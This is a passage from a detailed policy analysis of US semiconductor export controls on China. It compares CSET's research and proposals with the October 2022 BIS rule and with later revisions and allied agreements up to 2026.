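CSET researchers kept publishing on export controls while their former colleagues were writing them. Two CSET papers from 2022 are directly relevant to the choices officials faced.

In June, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, examined how the Chinese military gets AI chips. They searched 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of the chips. They found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon.

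The military had bought the chips through intermediaries. The researchers identified seven vendors, none of which appeared on the American lists of restricted buyers. CSET compared cracking down on the vendors to "whack-a-mole". The researchers also concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence from any government. The military also bought finished AI systems that used American chips from universities and private companies.

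This finding undermined Khan's earlier plan to keep selling chips to China but refuse military buyers. CSET now thought controls on particular users would probably not be enough. It proposed that the United States and its allies, especially Taiwan and South Korea, jointly adopt controls based on a chip's technical features. It still opposed an embargo on chip exports to China because it expected one to alienate those partners and endanger the American chip industry.

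Under the proposal, exporters would need a licence for every chip above a certain performance, but officials would still have to decide which Chinese buyers to approve, and the military could still buy through one that looks harmless. Officials could prevent this only by refusing almost everyone, which would come close to the embargo that CSET opposed.

A sample of 97 chips shows that the Chinese military could get American hardware, but reveals little about how much it used. eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report* notes that classified purchases might also look different. Later evidence supports the main finding. The research service WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests for specific models. Nearly half were for two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA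 Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. These tenders show demand for the restricted chips but do not establish that the military received them.

The study gave officials public evidence that Chinese military buyers were getting around the existing rules. It appeared after Biden had approved the controls, so it cannot have prompted them.

The other paper, CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, warned against controlling equipment exports without allies. Andre Barbe and Will Hunt wanted to know whether American toolmakers were moving production abroad, where ordinary American controls might not reach it. They used the companies' annual reports to calculate the share of floor space outside the United States. That share rose from 13 to 40 percent at Applied Materials and from zero to 67 percent at KLA between 2005 and 2020. Lam Research did not publish the figures.

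Floor space is a crude measure of production. The companies did not identify which buildings were factories every year, so part of the change may come from what the researchers could count. The shift looked much smaller in trade data. Exports of chipmaking equipment from countries such as Singapore had grown, but their share of world exports had stayed constant since 2015. The United States and Japan were still the largest exporters in 2020.

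The companies had mostly gone abroad for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as skilled workers, foreign acquisitions and closeness to Asian customers. Barbe and Hunt found no public statement in which any of them blamed trade tensions. But the three largest American toolmakers had told investors that, if necessary, they could supply Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List from their foreign factories. The government could use the FDPR to stop such shipments, but that would give companies a reason to remove American technology from their products. Barbe and Hunt therefore advised the United States to avoid unilateral equipment controls and to set up a new forum with its allies. Their CSET colleague Emily Weinstein also proposed a new export control regime in testimony to a congressional commission that year.

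### Taiwan and the letter to Nvidia

By the summer of 2022, officials had two reasons to hurry. Nvidia was preparing to begin full production of the H100, the successor to the A100, and officials wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. Export controls do little about chips already in China, so each month of delay could have added to the computing power China would keep. China's ability to make advanced chips was also still limited, and officials wanted to act while it had no good replacement for what they were about to cut off.

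On August 2, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises around the island. In the week after she left, almost two hundred Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, more than a dozen warships sailed nearby, and the Chinese military fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls and made steps already under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises. The Carnegie Endowment quotes an official who said China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

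Both sources are anonymous and may be the same person. Their account fits the earlier chronology, in which officials had a plan by late 2021 and Biden's approval a few months later. Estevez also told Congress in July, before Pelosi's trip, that he was reviewing export policy on China, and he later described the October rule as part of that review. The crisis can help explain why the government acted that autumn, but work on the policy had begun before it.

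On August 26, the government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China or Russia. BIS did this through an "is informed" letter, a rarely used instrument that lets it require a company to get a licence for certain exports when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use (Lowenstein Sandler, *Trade Matters*, 2022). The requirement took effect at once, and the public learned of it a few days later, when Nvidia disclosed it to investors. AMD faced a similar restriction (McGregor, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, 2022).

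The letter also covered future Nvidia chips, but only those that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. According to Converge Digest's *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* (2022), about $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales for the quarter were at risk.

The legal reason was that the chips might go to a "military end use" or "military end user", but the requirement applied to every Chinese customer. CSET's June study offers some support for this reasoning, since a seller could not tell from the buyer's name where a chip would end up.

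### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks later, on September 16, Sullivan gave the first public explanation of the change in policy in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. He said that the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and that this was no longer enough. Because technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips were so fundamental, he said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

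Under a sliding scale, the level of technology that China may buy rises as the leading fabs advance. If the leading fabs work at 3 nm, a two-generation rule lets China buy equipment for 7 nm, and once they reach 2 nm, it lets China buy equipment for 5 nm. Sullivan's new aim included no such automatic increase, and it went beyond the NSCAI's goal of a two-generation lead.

Former officials have since justified the change in different ways. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the two-generation rule belonged to the years after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival preparing to fight it. During the Cold War, he said, nobody had intended to let the Soviet Union follow two generations behind. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials made the change because they expected that China would soon be able to combine enough older chips to match the computing power of advanced ones,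 and that it would find ways around the extra cost and energy.

The technical reason fits poorly with CSET's original argument, which relied on the high cost of using older chips. If a government is willing to pay that cost, a modest lead has little value, and even a large one provides less time than CSET's calculations suggest.

Sullivan did not announce the rule in his speech, but people were already debating the expected controls. On the day he spoke, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that limits on older equipment would hurt American companies without doing much to stop Chinese innovation. It recommended that the United States concentrate on advancing the technology.

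On September 30, a week before the rule came out, Chhabra said at an event transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022) that letters like the one to Nvidia tend to be followed by a public rule, and that the administration would say more "relatively soon". He said it chose what to restrict on the principle that controlling a technology made no sense if China could copy it overnight or if a company in another country would supply it instead. He thought chipmaking equipment was too hard to reproduce for China to copy it quickly, and he called a multilateral approach "really crucial" to keeping companies in other countries from supplying restricted technology.

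### The decision to go first

That approach was not ready. The United States had been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for months, but both were reluctant to restrict their own companies. CSET's brief on toolmakers had cited press reports of American talks with Japan about a new control regime as early as January 2022. Chhabra told his Brookings audience that he had spoken to a key ally at 6:30 that morning. He said the administration preferred to negotiate with a few countries at a time because the talks affected some of their most profitable companies and had to stay confidential.

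The White House went ahead without its allies. On October 27, Estevez explained in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that allies had kept asking the United States to show it had "skin in the game", and he called the rule a "down payment". He said the allies had known the rule was coming and that he expected an agreement soon. They followed in 2023, so he was right that moving first would not prevent an agreement, though this does not prove that waiting would have failed.

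He also argued that American companies would not lose business to foreign rivals in the short term, because the eleven or so types of tool on the new list were made only in the United States. He conceded that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop competing tools over time. His argument addressed one danger of acting alone, but not the one Barbe and Hunt had described, that American toolmakers would move more of their work abroad.

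Officials could have applied the FDPR to equipment, as they did to chips, and restricted Dutch and Japanese machines without waiting for those governments. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this would have been more aggressive, and that he would have liked to do more, faster. It would also have imposed American law on the allies whose help Washington was seeking, which Khan had wanted to do sparingly.

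Critics also questioned whether the controls came too early. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether the United States had squandered leverage it might have needed later. A threat to cut off chips is useful only until a government carries it out, because the target then has a strong reason to find substitutes. But officials who wanted to stop the H100 from reaching China had to impose the controls, not just threaten them.

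### The reasons officials gave

In the rule, BIS justified the controls on military grounds. It wrote, in a passage quoted in *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, that advanced computing could improve military decision-making, planning and logistics, autonomous military systems, and the calculations used in weapons design. Estevez also cited sensors, precision-guided weapons and the surveillance of China's own population. He insisted that the controls were "purely about national security" and had nothing to do with damaging China's economy. When Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether he had weighed the economic harm against the military benefit, Estevez said it could be a consideration but national security would override it.

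That public position is narrower than what officials have said since. Biden's reported instruction to go for the jugular was about both economic and technological competition. Former officials told the Carnegie Endowment that they saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", because the chips already had uses in nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He called those justifications completely true and said the controls were long overdue, whatever one believed about future AI.

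Chhabra's account differs in emphasis. He told ChinaTalk that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest uses for people to understand. He conceded that those uses were real but did not need enough chips for export controls to affect them much. At the time, he struggled to get people to think a year or two ahead about a technology that was improving so fast.

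The Brookings transcript supports Chhabra's account. On September 30, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he listed large language models alongside modelling and weapons development among his concerns about advanced chips. The transcript matters because he was working for a company that builds language models when he gave the later account, and hindsight could have influenced it.

His concession also weakens Buchanan's claim that the older military uses were reason enough. A weapons laboratory needs relatively few chips and can probably get them through intermediaries, as CSET's procurement study showed. A ban covering every buyer in China is a much bigger obstacle for companies that need tens of thousands of chips to train a large model. Officials could want that without believing in AGI, but they had to believe that large-scale AI would matter to national security, which they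 could not yet prove in 2022.

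## What the October 2022 rule did and how it compares with CSET's advice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on October 7, and its restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect that day. The restrictions on what Americans may do for Chinese fabs followed on October 12, and those on chips and supercomputers on October 21. New technology controls often begin as a draft on which companies can comment. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS explains that it skipped this step because the need was urgent. Companies could comment until December 12, but all these restrictions were in force by the end of October.

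### The chip test

A chip needs a licence for export to China only if it reaches the thresholds for both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. The exporter calculates computing speed by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold is 4,800. Multiplying by length puts different kinds of arithmetic on the same scale, because a chip can typically perform twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The threshold for data exchange is 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), counting every connection except those to the chip's working memory.

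Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its computing score is 4,992 either way (312 × 16 or 624 × 8). BIS does not count the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. The A100 exchanges data with other GPUs at 600 GB/s, so it reaches both limits and needs a licence. Its score is only 4 percent above the computing limit and its connection speed exactly equals the connection limit, so officials evidently set the limits with this chip in mind.

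By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It has the same computing speed as the A100, and so the same score of 4,992, but Nvidia cut the connection between GPUs to 400 GB/s. Adding the link to the host computer, about 64 GB/s, still leaves it well short of 600. The rule covers only chips that reach both limits, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without a licence. Customers lost little performance. Moving data between GPUs takes 1.5 times as long on an A800, so a job that spends a fifth of its time on such transfers on an A100 would take 10 percent longer.

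Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that BIS tested connection speed in order to restrict only chips built to work together in data centres, and not the powerful processors in products such as games consoles. But a company can slow a chip's connection far more easily than it can design a new chip, and BIS dropped this part of the test in 2023.

### Supercomputers

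Many chips below the limits can add up to a powerful machine, so BIS restricted supercomputers separately. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of 400 racks of BIS's example size. Anyone who knows that a chip is going into such a machine in China needs a licence, even if the chip is far weaker than an A100.

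The legal definition of a supercomputer is broader than the ordinary one. By Nvidia's figures, an A800 can perform up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 5,100 of them make 100 petaflops. Spread over 400 racks, that is about 13 chips per rack, fewer than two ordinary eight-chip servers hold. A Chinese company that matched the 25,000 chips reportedly used for GPT-4 would probably be building a supercomputer under this definition, and its A800s would need a licence after all. But the requirement depends on what the seller knows, and a seller dealing with a distributor may not know where the chips will end up. BIS expected the supercomputer rule to produce only five extra licence applications a year.

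### Fabs, tools and parts

The restrictions on supplying a fab in China depend on what the fab makes. BIS set a limit for each of the main kinds of chip:

| Kind of chip | Purpose | The fab counts as advanced if it makes | Leading Chinese maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Computation | Chips with non-planar transistors, or at 16/14 nm and below | SMIC, 14 nm |
| DRAM | Working memory | Chips at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less | CXMT, 17 nm current or planned in 2021 |
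| NAND | Long-term storage | Chips with 128 or more layers | YMTC, 128 layers or more |

A half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip. Non-planar transistors have parts that stand up from the silicon surface, usually a thin fin, and the large foundries adopted them at 16 or 14 nm. Node names are partly marketing, so a fab could rename its 14 nm process "17 nm". Including non-planar transistors in the definition solves this problem because an engineer can check for fins with a microscope.

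Once a fab counts as advanced, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to American export rules, even a replacement valve, if they know it will be used to make chips there. The requirement covers the whole facility, so American companies can't sell even old equipment to the plant where SMIC makes its 14 nm chips. CSIS concluded that the government was trying to put that production line out of business, along with YMTC's most advanced plants. An exporter who doesn't know what a fab makes still needs a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology.

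BIS also added eleven kinds of tool to the control list for every buyer in China. All are deposition tools, mostly for making the metal contacts and wiring of advanced chips. One kind can coat copper wiring with a layer of cobalt no more than 10 nm thick. Another fills openings narrower than 40 nm with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps.

A Chinese company that cannot buy American chipmaking tools might try to build its own with American parts. The rule therefore requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. This requirement applies regardless of the 16 nm limit. It covers parts for almost any lithography machine that can print features smaller than 2,500 nm, a level the industry passed decades ago, and so includes parts for SMEE's 90 nm machine.

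### Americans working for Chinese fabs

Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical data, but in the October 2022 rule BIS also restricted what "US persons" may do. Sheehan (2022) explains in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the term covers citizens, permanent residents, anyone living in the United States, and American companies. They need a licence to ship, help ship or service items for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the items are otherwise outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer employed by ASML could no longer repair a Dutch machine at SMIC's 14 nm plant without a licence.

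The legal basis for this is a stretch. Congress had given BIS authority over Americans' support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence. Earlier controls using this authority generally applied only when people knew they were contributing to one of these. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell what a chip was for, and that advanced chips could help design weapons. It therefore told Americans they needed a licence to support any advanced fab in China, even if they could not tell how the chips would be used.

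The effect was immediate. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* reports that ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule, and that at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip companies were American citizens. These executives might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship or residence. Equipment makers withdrew support staff from Chinese fabs. Many of the machines need maintenance every couple of days to keep running, as Sheehan points out, so losing the engineers could hurt a fab much sooner than losing the chance to buy new machines.

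### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a control on American exports alone would have missed most of them. BIS used the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to cover them. A foreign-made chip now comes under American control if it reaches both limits in the chip test, is going to China, and has one of two links to American technology. Either the chip itself is the product of certain American technology or software, or the plant that made it uses essential equipment that is. No advanced fab works without American equipment, so in practice the rule covers every China-bound chip that reaches the limits.

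The same provision applies to chip designs leaving China. A Chinese company that uses American software to design an AI chip above the limits needs an American licence to send the design to TSMC for manufacture. If the company has no licence, TSMC may not make the chip. BIS justified claiming this authority over exports from China by saying that chips designed by Chinese companies had been diverted to the Chinese military before.

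BIS wrote a similar FDPR provision for supercomputers and another for 28 organisations already on the Entity List. The 28 include the National University of Defense Technology, the supercomputing centre in Wuxi that houses Sunway TaihuLight, and the surveillance companies SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua. The Entity List provision applies regardless of a chip's performance, and CSIS concluded that these organisations could no longer have chips of any kind made abroad.

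Sheehan notes that BIS did not extend the FDPR to chipmaking equipment. Tokyo Electron and ASML could therefore keep selling their own machines to SMIC as long as their governments allowed it and no Americans took part.

### Who could still get a licence

BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial. The main exception is for fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or from listed friendly countries, including South Korea and Taiwan. BIS decides applications for these fabs case by case, considering the level of technology, the fab's customers and its compliance plans. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix soon obtained one-year authorisations to continue operating in China. Chip buyers have no such exception, so even an American company that wants A100s for its data centre in China faces the presumption of denial.

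A temporary licence, valid until April 7, 2023, let companies from outside China keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China for customers in other countries. BIS estimated that it would receive about 1,700 additional licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them because of the chip controls. It expected only 25 from the restrictions on supplying advanced fabs and toolmakers, probably because China had so few of either.

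### CSET's options beside the rule

Khan had set out thirteen options in January 2021, numbered 1A to 8. They compare with the rule as follows:

| Option | Adopted? | What the October 2022 rule did |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Lithography machines only | No | Added no lithography machines to the control list |
| 1B. Other important tools, together with Japan | Partly | Restricted American tools without Japan |
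| 1C. All important tools | Partly | Covered every American tool going to an advanced fab, but left Dutch and Japanese sales to those governments |
| 2. Photomasks and photoresists | Partly | Covered American materials going to an advanced fab, but not those from Japan, the main supplier of photoresists |
| 3. Design software adapted to Chinese fabs | Partly | Covered software sent to an advanced fab, but had no provision aimed at fabs sharing their data with American software companies |
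| 4A. Design software for Chinese chip designers | Mostly not | Left general sales open, but stopped designers from using foreign fabs to make chips above the limits |
| 4B. Licences for processor designs | Partly | Restricted technology for chips above the limits |
| 5. Process design kits for Chinese software companies | No | Kept an existing exemption for many of these kits |
| 6A. Controls by the countries with advanced fabs | No | Was an American measure only |
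| 6B. FDPR for chips | Yes | Applied the FDPR to chips above the limits for every buyer in China |
| 6C. Counting American designs under the de minimis rule | No | Left the de minimis rule unchanged |
| 7. Chip designs that Chinese fabs could manufacture | Partly | Restricted the same technology as under 4B |
| 8. Cloud computing | No | Contained no cloud provision |

The rule includes only option 6B in full, which Khan had wanted to reserve for major dangers and for bargaining with reluctant allies. Counting options this way is slightly unfair to him, because many were alternatives in a decision tree and no government following his advice would have used them all. But BIS also departed from the tree by restricting tools, some design technology and chips in a single rule, although Khan had kept controls on chip design as a fallback.

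Most Chinese designers could still buy American design software under the October rule, although CSIS describes the rule as blocking China's access to it. The rule therefore matches option 4A less closely than CSIS's description suggests. But once designers had finished an advanced design, no fab abroad could make the chip without a licence. In August 2022, BIS had restricted design software for gate-all-around transistors, which were expected to replace fin-based ones. Khan had suggested an equally narrow control, but BIS was carrying out a 2021 decision by the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

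### Where the rule matches CSET's advice

The rule follows Khan's conditions for equipment controls more closely than it follows his options. BIS chose 16 nm, one of the two thresholds he had preferred. He had also suggested using non-planar transistors to identify the AI chips that governments should monitor, and BIS used the same feature to identify advanced fabs.

Both choices have other explanations. Chip engineers commonly treat the change to fin-shaped transistors as a boundary between generations, so BIS did not need CSET to point it out. The Trump administration's listing of SMIC had also shown that a 10 nm threshold stopped almost nothing. Khan had explained why in an endnote, but the officials who handled SMIC's licences for nearly two years almost certainly noticed the flaw themselves. Raising the threshold to 14 or 16 nm was the obvious fix, and the NSCAI had also mentioned 16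 nm.

The rule's memory limits suggest that its thresholds did not come from CSET, because Khan's table covered only logic chips, not DRAM or NAND. Every limit in the rule is close to the level that the best Chinese company had reached or was planning to reach. Officials may have started by asking what it would take to stop SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, whereas Khan started from the cost of using older chips.

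The resemblance is more specific when it comes to applying a 16 nm limit. Khan had proposed judging tools other than lithography machines by the fab they were going to. BIS did almost the same, but it judged each fab separately, while Khan had considered refusing tools to every fab of a company that owned an advanced one. However, BIS already had controls based on how an item would be used, and the military-use rules it widened in 2020 worked in a similar way.

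The list of eleven tools draws less on CSET's work. Khan's best candidates for control outside lithography were atomic layer etching, ion implantation and inspection tools. None is on the list, which consists entirely of deposition tools. His longer table of chokepoints did include advanced deposition, but he thought controlling it would require cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Estevez said the tools were chosen because only American companies made them. The US had decided to act alone, so it needed a list of such tools, whereas Khan had written his list for a group of allies.

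The rule includes the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs that Khan recommended, but this is weak evidence that the recommendation influenced the rule. BIS had already applied the same standard to Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, and the NSCAI had recommended it for lithography. The rule's use of the FDPR is also weak evidence of influence, because officials had already used the FDPR against Huawei and Russia.

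For fabs in China that belonged to allied companies, Khan had recommended an exemption if their owners obeyed the controls on chips. BIS's case-by-case reviews, which consider customers and compliance plans, come close to this. Khan also recommended refusing supplies for new sites, which the rule does not explicitly do. But any official who looked at a list of fabs in China would have seen the need for an exemption. Khan's list included a TSMC fab at 16 nm and an SK Hynix fab at 18 nm, exactly at the rule's limits for logic and DRAM. Without an exemption, the United States would have been cutting off supplies to its allies' factories while asking those allies for help.

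Khan had wanted lenient rules on sharing technical data with Chinese engineers in the United States. BIS exempted such sharing, known as "deemed exports", from the new licence requirements for advanced chips and the eleven kinds of tool. The exemption fits CSET's advice well, but American chip companies, which employ the engineers, also had good reason to want it.

The control on parts for Chinese toolmakers is harder to trace to an earlier policy. Sheehan identifies it as one of two new elements in the rule, along with the limits on US persons. CSET had recommended restricting components in its March 2021 paper on China's equipment industry, so it is more likely to have influenced this control than the threshold or the FDPR. The NSCAI had also recommended restricting components. Both meant a few specialised items, mostly for EUV machines. BIS covered every American part for almost every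 kind of machine, so at most it took the general idea from them.

CSET also anticipated the form of the chip test. Khan had suggested a performance threshold that only server chips would meet, and the rule's connection limit serves that purpose. In June 2022, CSET's study of military purchases again proposed controls based on a chip's technical features. But the United States had restricted exports of fast computers by their speed since the Cold War, so BIS already had experience with such limits. Khan would have used his threshold to decide which sales companies had to report, while BIS used its own to decide which sales to stop.

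### Commercial buyers

That change of purpose is the largest difference between the rule and CSET's advice. The rule applies the same presumption of denial to an online retailer in Shanghai as to a weapons laboratory. Khan had wanted commercial buyers to keep their access, and CSET still opposed an embargo in June 2022.

Part of the rule is close to what Khan proposed. The FDPR provision for 28 listed organisations cuts off supercomputing centres, universities with military ties and surveillance companies, which are the kinds of buyer he wanted to exclude. If BIS had stopped there, it would have followed CSET's advice on chip sales fairly closely, apart from acting without allies. But it also banned sales of advanced chips to everyone else in China.

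CSIS defends the wider ban by pointing to the 2015 ban on selling Intel's Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputing centres, which CSET had used to argue the other side. CSET's researchers had cited Sunway TaihuLight as proof that the 2015 ban backfired. According to CSIS, the National University of Defense Technology, another target of that ban, kept building supercomputers with the latest Xeons, which it bought through shell companies. Both accounts can be true, because they concern different machines. The United States should keep selling chips if the main problem is that a ban creates a domestic rival, but if the main problem is that the military buys through others, selling to anyone in China defeats the purpose of the ban.

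Officials could answer CSET's worry about domestic rivals by pointing to the rest of the rule. After the August letter to Nvidia, critics had objected that Chinese chip designers would gain the revenue Nvidia lost. CSIS considered this criticism valid as long as the letter was the whole policy. The October rule cut those designers off from foreign fabs for their best chips and cut Chinese fabs off from American tools. Flynn had argued in 2020 that restricting chips could work once chipmaking equipment was controlled. The rule's equipment controls took effect only two weeks before its chip controls, and Nvidia's sales had stopped before either.

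Sheehan explains why this might not be enough. Chip designers, fabs and toolmakers improve by working with one another, and the rule forces Chinese companies, which had usually preferred better foreign partners, to work together. He sees the controls on parts and on US persons as a bet that losing foreign components and engineers will hurt Chinese companies more than this cooperation helps them. On this reading, the departures from CSET's advice depend on each other, because banning chips for commercial buyers gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to replace the whole supply chain, so the US needed tighter controls on everything that might help them do it.

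### Engineers

The limits on US persons differ from CSET's advice less than they first appear to, because CSET had also wanted to keep foreign engineers' know-how out of China and make it harder for Chinese fabs to get their machines repaired.

CSET proposed that each government control its own companies' data, whereas BIS controlled Americans and, through them, some of the business of the foreign companies that employed them. None of Khan's thirteen options resembles this. The legal tool came from the 2018 export control law and BIS's earlier rules on Americans who support foreign military intelligence, so officials familiar with those rules are a more likely source of the idea than CSET.

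### Acting alone

Khan had made allied participation a condition of any control. In the rule, BIS described the new licence requirements as unilateral and promised to replace them if an international regime adopted its own. CSIS reports that American officials admitted at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

One of Khan's arguments supports acting before allies did. Like Estevez, he thought allies would be more willing to restrict their tools if the United States gave up sales too. But he used this to argue for including American tools in a joint control. The rule also lacked the research money he had hoped would win over allied governments. The CHIPS and Science Act, passed that summer, committed $52.7 billion to American chip research, manufacturing and training, but it did not compensate ASML or Tokyo Electron for giving up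 Chinese customers.

### Computing power abroad

The rule restricts chips going to China but not Chinese companies' use of chips elsewhere. A company in Beijing could rent time on A100s in an American or Singaporean data centre. Khan's option 8 would have blocked large purchases of such computing time. Officials may have had the same trouble as Khan finding a law that allowed such a control.

Chinese companies could also own the chips if they kept them outside China. CSIS pointed out, for example, that the controls did not cover a Chinese company's operations in India. It worried that Chinese cloud companies would order 10 percent more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign data centres and smuggle the surplus home. Even without smuggling, engineers in China could use the chips abroad over the internet.

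## Revisions, allied controls and results, 2023–2026

When BIS issued the October 2022 rule, ASML and Nikon could still sell China the ArF immersion machines that CSET had most wanted to withhold. Over the next four years the United States persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt controls, revised its own rules several times and, under President Trump, relaxed some of them. These years also provide the first evidence on CSET's forecasts, but the evidence is imperfect because Khan and his colleagues were predicting the effects of controls that no government has imposed in full.

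### The agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

President Biden hosted the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers at the White House in January 2023, and the three governments reached an agreement by the end of the month. In March, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the Netherlands agreed to restrict ASML's most advanced immersion machines, such as the NXT:2000i.

Khan had wanted the two governments to block exports of all immersion machines. The Dutch still let many Chinese fabs buy an older model, the NXT:1980Di, although it can make 7 nm chips. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, reports that China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the category that includes ArF immersion, between 2021 and 2024. Later restrictions reduced the number of models available and the number of fabs that may buy them.

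The allies also set easier terms for maintenance. American companies may not service machines in restricted fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies may still do routine work. Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that the allies did restrict major repairs. He worried less about routine servicing, "which the Chinese can do on their own". In 2020, Khan and Flynn had assumed that China could not, and predicted that its advanced production lines would wear out and close. If Estevez is right, those lines will last much longer than Khan and Flynn expected.

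### The 2023 and 2024 revisions

BIS revised its test for controlled chips in October 2023, dropping the limit on interconnect speed that Nvidia's A800 and the similar H800 had stayed under. A computing performance score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence, so both chips needed one.

A designer might still have avoided the controls by replacing one large chip with several small ones. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For the A100 this is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6. A chip with half the area and half the score has the same density, and the 2023 rule restricts chips of that density if they score 1,600 or more.

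CSIS also reports that BIS extended the chip controls to 43 more countries. Another change requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, even at its offices in other countries (Crowell & Moring, 2026). BIS also extended the equipment controls to more types of chipmaking tool and 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. CSIS puts its speed at up to 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes a second for ordinary memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied the entire market in 2023, and Huawei's best AI processors depended on Samsung's HBM. HBM was a chokepoint by CSET's definition, but it was missing from the list in Khan's 2021 brief, which dealt mostly with logic chips.

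CSET's Barbe and Hunt had reported in 2022 that American toolmakers could supply restricted Chinese companies from their factories abroad. BIS closed this gap in the same revision by applying the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to such equipment. In some cases a single American chip is enough to bring a machine under US control. This makes it harder for companies to escape the controls by removing American technology, which Barbe and Hunt had feared they would do.

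A third gap arose because SMIC had joined an advanced fab to an older one with an automated overhead track that carried wafers between them. American companies could legally supply the older fab, whose machines could then process wafers for the advanced one. Khan had thought diversion unlikely because the machines are hard to move, but SMIC did not have to move any. As a precaution, he had suggested refusing supplies to any company that owned an advanced fab, which would have prevented this. Since 2024 the Commerce Department has told exporters to treat a physical connection between fabs as a warning sign.

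Khan probably worked on some of these changes while at Commerce, though his CSET biography does not link him to any particular provision. He now advises the House Select Committee on the CCP, which has called for broader equipment controls.

### Chip sales under Trump

The second Trump administration first tightened the controls, then loosened them. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit the 2023 limits, and in July it said it would allow them again. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the much stronger H200 with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include certifying that the United States has enough of the chips, having a third party test them there, and checking customers.

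Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the H200 has a computing score of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. Estevez said he would not have allowed the sales.

The Trump administration's policy looks more like Khan's advice than the Biden administration's ban did, because Khan wanted commercial buyers in China to get advanced chips after checks. But he meant those sales to follow controls that kept China from building its own advanced fabs. The Trump administration eased the chip controls while Chinese fabs could still buy some of the machines Khan wanted to deny them.

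### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid much of the effect of the chip controls by renting chips in another country. Khan described this "backdoor" in 2021 and proposed that cloud providers check the identity and plans of large customers. But a 2023 CSET article, excerpted in CNAS (2023), advised against controlling cloud access for entities in China because such controls seemed unworkable and might have bad side effects.

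The government also created confusion about chips that Chinese companies own abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS stated on May 31, 2026 that its 2023 requirement for such subsidiaries had applied all along.

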